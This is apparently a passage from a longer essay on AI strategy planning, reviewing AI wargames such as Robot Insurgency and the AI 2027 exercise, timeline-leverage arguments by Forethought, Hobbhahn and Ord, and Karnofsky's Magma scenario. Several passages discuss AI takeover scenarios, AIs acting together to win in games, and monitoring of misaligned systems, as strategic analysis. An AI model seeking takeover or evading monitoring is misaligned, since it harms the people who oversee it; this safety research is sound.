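Games leave out much of the technical detail in a written plan. A player running an AI company can announce a programme of adversarial training, but has only a few minutes to explain it. The facilitator then has to decide whether it worked, which alignment researchers can't yet determine. The 2022 nearcasts didn't settle this either, but Karnofsky had room to explain how each measure might fail.

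A player of the AI Futures game made a related complaint in the comments on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. They wanted to trust that the game was responding accurately to creative strategies, but felt that the outcome depended on how much time the game master had for improvised decisions.

The post itself is about The Endgame, D. Scott Phoenix's game for about 40 players, which has the same problem on a larger scale. Teams could attempt almost anything the game master would accept. Three players representing the public spent two rounds being anxious and then tried to launch some sort of coup against the US government. The post's writer, a game designer, wanted to give each team limited computing power, talent and money. This would make games easier to repeat and compare, but whoever designs the game would still have to decide how much each resource adds to safety or military power.

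A referee's beliefs also determine what kind of AI the players face. After the report on "Optimal China", one reader objected that the future would contain thousands or millions of AIs with different goals rather than a handful. The reply was that copies running in one company's data centres share nearly the same instructions and would act together. In that game, the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the computing power and money. This is a reasonable simplification, but a referee who shared the reader's view would have run a different game, in which the AIs might have found it harder to win.

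Using a game to test a forecast is especially difficult when the same people produce both. The AI Futures Project drew on its exercises when it wrote AI 2027, and it bases the exercise's starting point and pace on that scenario. Players may find the story plausible after four hours of play, but that doesn't show that its pace is right.

Repeating a game helps with a different problem, which is that one group's result may be due to chance. Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times, with small changes between runs. An outcome with a 47% chance in each game would still happen in all four about 5% of the time ($0.47^4\approx 0.05$). After 30 games the evidence is much stronger, since even an outcome with a 90% chance in each game would happen in all 30 only about 4% of the time. But repetition only shows how similar people would play the same game.

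### Did the games grow out of the nearcasts?

RAND's instructions closely resemble Karnofsky's assumption. Smith and colleagues set Robot Insurgency 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology and geopolitics would not have changed significantly. However, they credit the Day After method, which RAND researchers had developed and described by 2003. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's former employer, helped fund the work. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and the funding doesn't show that anyone borrowed Karnofsky's ideas.

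Intelligence Rising can't have begun as a response to the 2022 nearcasts. Its designers' 2024 paper covers four years of games, so people were playing it by about 2020. The post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* took its inspiration from five political exercises rather than from the nearcasts. In those exercises, 175 people explored what would happen if an authoritarian won the US presidency.

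The AI Futures Project has the closest personal connection. It thanks Cotra and Karnofsky, among many others, for reviewing AI 2027, but doesn't mention nearcasting when it describes the exercise. None of these designers is known to have named the nearcasts as a source. The AI Futures Project is much more clearly linked to a later game for leaders of the animal movement. *AGI animals wargame* reports that the game's organisers ran the AI 2027 exercise once without changes, then adapted it.

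The evidence therefore doesn't support calling the games successors to the nearcasts. Game designers also have their own practical reason to assume a familiar world, since players with two hours and no preparation don't have time to learn an unfamiliar one.

### Players and real officials

A player who orders a cyberattack doesn't have to live with the consequences, so may be bolder than an official would be. Many players have also never done the jobs they take on in the game. The participant table for Robot Insurgency lists 50 places across four runs. Current or former government principals and staff filled 17 of them, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One run had no current or former principals.

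Even experienced officials may act differently in a game than they would in office. Smith and colleagues asked for light role-play, in which players represented their office's interests but weren't bound by those interests or by how any real person had done the job. A former official could recommend what seemed wise without facing the pressure a president or department would apply.

The designers reply that they aren't trying to predict what officials will do. Smith and colleagues use games to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter, and they want a wide range of players because each may notice something different. They expect to need many more runs before they can judge which policies are best. Girven, who helps run the RAND series, adds that preparedness takes practice and that the games bring structured feedback to a still largely speculative field.

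This is a good defence of asking players what information and plans they would need, but a weaker one of drawing conclusions about behaviour, such as how readily a government would escalate. "Feedback" may be too strong a word, because the players are responding to a hypothetical future, which Karnofsky worried people were bad at reasoning about. But the Robot Insurgency players wanted to identify the attacker quickly, and any official deciding whether to confront China or ask for its help would need to know who the attacker was, regardless of how well the players imitated the National Security Council.

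## Reasons for planning for the near case first

Most of the plans, scenarios and games so far concern the next few years. Their creators could have planned for AI that arrives in 2040 instead, which would give people more time to prepare but require planners to guess far more. Karnofsky gave several reasons for starting with the near case and called all of them speculative.

The near case is the easiest to picture because a planner who assumes that AI comes soon can mostly work with the companies, governments and training methods that exist now. Planning for AI in 30 years requires first guessing which ones will exist by then.

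Karnofsky also thought the work would be more valuable if transformative AI came soon. People would have little time to respond to each development, so it would help more to have thought things through in advance. Most of the world would also be caught by surprise, and the few people already paying attention would probably make an unusually large difference.

Lastly, people could repeat the exercise as the world changes and compare their conclusions. Karnofsky could imagine learning more this way than by refining a plan for AI 30 years away. He didn't consider it a good way to learn, but he knew of few others. Hobbhahn's 2025 plan is a rough test of this idea. He treated readable reasoning as essential, which made sense only once reasoning models existed. But he also assumed a much shorter delay than Karnofsky had, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between their plans comes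 from changes in the world.

A scenario isn't more likely or more important because it is easy to picture, though it may seem so. Ease matters if it leads to better plans. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that it does, because people are "better able to nearcast" how developers would build general AI if they built it soon, and so can act more effectively. That seems right about companies and training methods. But Karnofsky's scenario is easy to picture partly because it focuses on one large decision, and that focus doesn't add to a planner's knowledge of the near future.

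Some of these arguments are older than the nearcasts. In November 2020, Kokotajlo asked in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* whether he should act as if AI were coming soon because fewer people would be working on safety in that case. The LessWrong discussion included the point that people know more about AI that is close, including which projects would build it. A planner who gives these reasons may therefore not have got them from Karnofsky, although Delaney's use of "nearcast" as a verb suggests that at least the word had spread.

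### Hobbhahn's 10%

Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) gives a median forecast in which an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and companies run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He expected the existing method of a big training run followed by extensive fine-tuning to be enough, though he conceded that a hardware shortage might slow progress.

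He argued that there should be a plan if readers find these dates merely plausible, for example more than 10% likely, which is a much weaker claim than this forecast. This is persuasive, because a plan takes a few people some months of work and might prevent enormous harm. But the same argument could easily justify a plan for AI in 2035. A 10% chance is reason enough for somebody to prepare for the near case, though it doesn't settle how much of everyone's effort should go there.

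### Forethought's comparison of leverage

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a given time. A planner should then weight leverage by how likely that time is. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

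For work against an AI takeover,

$$\text{leverage}=\Delta p\times V,$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the work raises the chance of avoiding takeover, and $V$ is how good the future would be by default if people avoid it. Other work tries to improve that future, for instance by preventing coups. Its leverage is the improvement in $V$ multiplied by the default chance of avoiding takeover.

People who favour the near case usually argue about $\Delta p$. If AI comes soon, the risk is probably higher and fewer people are working to reduce it. But a later arrival gives those people time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Taylor and MacAskill put the past growth of the effective altruism community, to which many of them belong, at 10–25% a year. Eight more years of such growth would make it two to six times as large. Governments would also have eight more years to notice the problem, though,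 and might deal with it without much help.

Taylor and MacAskill think planners have neglected $V$. Each estimated it by multiplying the chances that humanity avoids extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, gives power to people with good enough values, and doesn't go wrong in reflecting on those values or combining them. Taylor got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill got 0.044 and 0.068. On Taylor's figures, a person should aim at the 2027 case only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in it than in the 2035 case, or by at least 54% more on MacAskill's figures.

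Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, China's in particular, to have more influence by then. (Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, although the published total is 0.14. The order stays the same.)

These numbers are very uncertain. The two estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, and the authors wrote that on another day they might have ranked the near case highest. They cared more about the principle that the comparison should include $V$, which seems hard to dispute.

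They concluded that work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is two to ten years from full automation. Experienced people who can start immediately should plan for the early end of that range. Funders should plan for the later end, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027, and if automation comes later they might be able to hire huge numbers of AI workers. Work to improve a future without takeover probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

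Forethought's paper challenges the short-timeline plans less than its title suggests. Hobbhahn wrote mostly about takeover, for companies that could act at once, and Forethought also advises people in that position to focus on the near case. The conclusion is a bigger problem for Karnofsky's original purpose, because in 2022 he was a funder trying to decide what to fund.

### An example with invented numbers

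Suppose a safety researcher must choose between a project that prepares for AI arriving within two years and one that prepares for AI arriving in about ten (both numbers are invented).

| | Near case | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 50% |
| Takeover risk removed, in percentage points | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value of a future without takeover | 1 | 1.4 |
| Leverage | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Probability times leverage | 0.06 | 0.07 |

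Work on the near case has more than twice the leverage, but its expected benefit is slightly lower because the near case is less likely. With the other numbers fixed, the near case becomes the better choice again once its probability rises above about 23%. A funder who could remove only 0.12 points of risk in the near case should prefer the later one even if both were 50% likely, because the expected reduction would be 0.06 points in the near case and 0.07 in the later one.

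At Hobbhahn's 10%, the near case scores 0.03, less than half the later case's score. But the example assumes every project is equally useful, and the first decent plan for the near case may be worth far more than the fiftieth. So the plan he asked for could still be worth writing even if the near case has lower priority overall.

### Hedging and betting

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people shouldn't plan around a single date. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by the end of that year. He gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

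Ord wants people to hedge by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for transformative AI arriving early than the probability alone would justify. He thinks governments do far too little of this. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early date instead of hedging, and neglecting projects that take years to have an effect. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much effect. Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he also called it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret over the one that does the most good.

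Readers of *Broad Timelines* disagreed about its implications. One reader thought most people should still focus on the near case, partly because work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later dates transfers less well. This is a strong practical argument, because a company that builds good monitors for 2027 can keep improving them until 2035, but a research field that matures in 2035 would come too late to help if AI arrives in 2027.

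Another reader denied that the AI safety community was hedging well. The reader argued that if AI is close, researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time, so more people should be trying to delay AI. On this view, taking the near case seriously means campaigning for a pause more than improving the advice for Magma.

### Two orders of arrival

Planners have to guess which large changes AI will bring first, as well as when. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) discusses the possible orders. In what it calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve very rapidly, so superintelligent systems arrive in a world much like today's. In a turbocharged economy, AI first takes on larger and larger tasks across many industries. Research of every kind speeds up, some people become enormously rich, and many others lose their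 jobs. The intelligence explosion comes later, in a society that has lived for years with AI agents of roughly human ability.

Karnofsky's scenario follows the sudden order. Forethought argues that planners who think only about the arrival of general AI are implicitly betting on this order. The bet might be reasonable if progress were too fast for other uses of AI to spread, or if early planners could do an unusual amount of good in such a world. But today's systems already seem close to transforming other parts of life, and technology rarely advances in large jumps. The sudden order is also easier to visualise, which Karnofsky had presented as a benefit but Forethought worries draws too much attention to it.

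Forethought doesn't go through Magma's plan, but its account suggests that parts of the plan would still be good advice after AI had changed the economy. Strong security would still make sense because valuable models would still attract thieves. Testing, monitoring and using trusted systems to align stronger ones would also still make sense, and companies might do all of this better after years of trial and error with weaker agents. On the sudden path, preparing to automate safety research matters most, and Forethought thinks a coordinated slowdown may also be worth preparing for.

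Advice that depends on particular people would go out of date. Karnofsky wanted companies to learn which competitors and officials would listen to a warning. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, a burst bubble may have removed some of the leading AI companies, and China may be ahead in chips. Contacts made in 2026 might be of little use by then. An agency like IAIA, which relies on the quiet respect of governments, might also struggle once AI had become a bitter political issue and officials couldn't keep up with industry.

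The dangers of Karnofsky's third phase might also come first, because in a rapidly growing economy wealth and control could become concentrated long before developers had dealt with misaligned AI. Forethought therefore recommends early work on legal and technical rules for AI agents, and on keeping liberal governments relevant and legitimate. It also suggests trying to change the order of events by speeding up uses of AI that help people coordinate or do safety research. A planner who assumes that little will have changed when transformative AI arrives is unlikely to consider this.

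### Questions to leave for later

Some strategy researchers give another reason to concentrate on the near future. They expect AI to increase humanity's capacity for strategic research 100-fold in very roughly five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. Work today on a question nobody needs to answer until then may therefore add almost nothing. They would postpone most work on dividing up space, laws for living with superintelligent agents, and detailed rules for AI welfare. They would keep working on questions that affect earlier decisions, such as which checks on power will stop working as AI spreads, and whether AI might seek power before it becomes superintelligent.

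This argument favours early decisions no matter when transformative AI arrives, but it also counts against some nearcasting. The same researchers would postpone much of the work that assumes superintelligence will arrive in a world like today's, because they expect other changes to come first.

One critic accepted the reasoning but doubted that AI help would arrive reliably. If there is a 50% chance that AI later does over 100 times as much work on a question, and a 50% chance that it adds nothing, work done today keeps about half its value. Topics often differ in value by more than that. If extra work on a question brings diminishing (logarithmic) returns, and $q$ is the chance that no help comes, the value of $x$ hours is proportional to $q\log x$, and the value of an extra hour is proportional to $q/x$. Total value is therefore highest when hours are divided in proportion to $q$. A question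 with a 50% chance of later help would get half as much work as an equally important one with no such chance, and a question with a 90% chance would get a tenth as much.

The critic thought it was hard to be more than 90% sure of timely AI help on most questions, because outsiders might not have access to the best systems, the decision might come sooner than expected, and AI might become good at engineering well before it was any good at philosophy. One of the researchers replied that higher confidence is sometimes reasonable. He gave the example of people before the industrial revolution, who could have safely predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. He also thought the worlds without timely help looked significantly worse, and that people might be able to make them less likely.

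Other readers pointed out that AI can speed up thinking more easily than preparations that take time, such as building political coalitions or defences against engineered diseases. People may also need to work on a question themselves before they can recognise a good answer, much as employers hire better for jobs they know how to do. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar worry about automated alignment research.

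Magma could leave much of its third phase to later research, but far less of the deployment problem, because it has to decide how far to trust its first transformative system before it can safely rely on that system's advice.
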